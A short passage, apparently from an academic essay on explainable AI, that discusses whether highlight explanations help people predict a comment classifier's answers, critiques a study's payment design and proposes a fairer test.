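The study by Carton and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people can predict a classifier's answer from its highlights, because one group saw the highlights without the prediction. If the highlights had revealed how the classifier judged comments, this group might have given the classifier's answer more often. They gave it 43.6% of the time, compared with 43.2% for people who saw no highlights. However, this isn't a fair test of prediction, because participants were paid to match the crowd and had no reason to imitate the classifier. A fair test would use the same comments and highlights but pay people for guessing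 the classifier's answer, then change a highlighted word and ask them to guess again.
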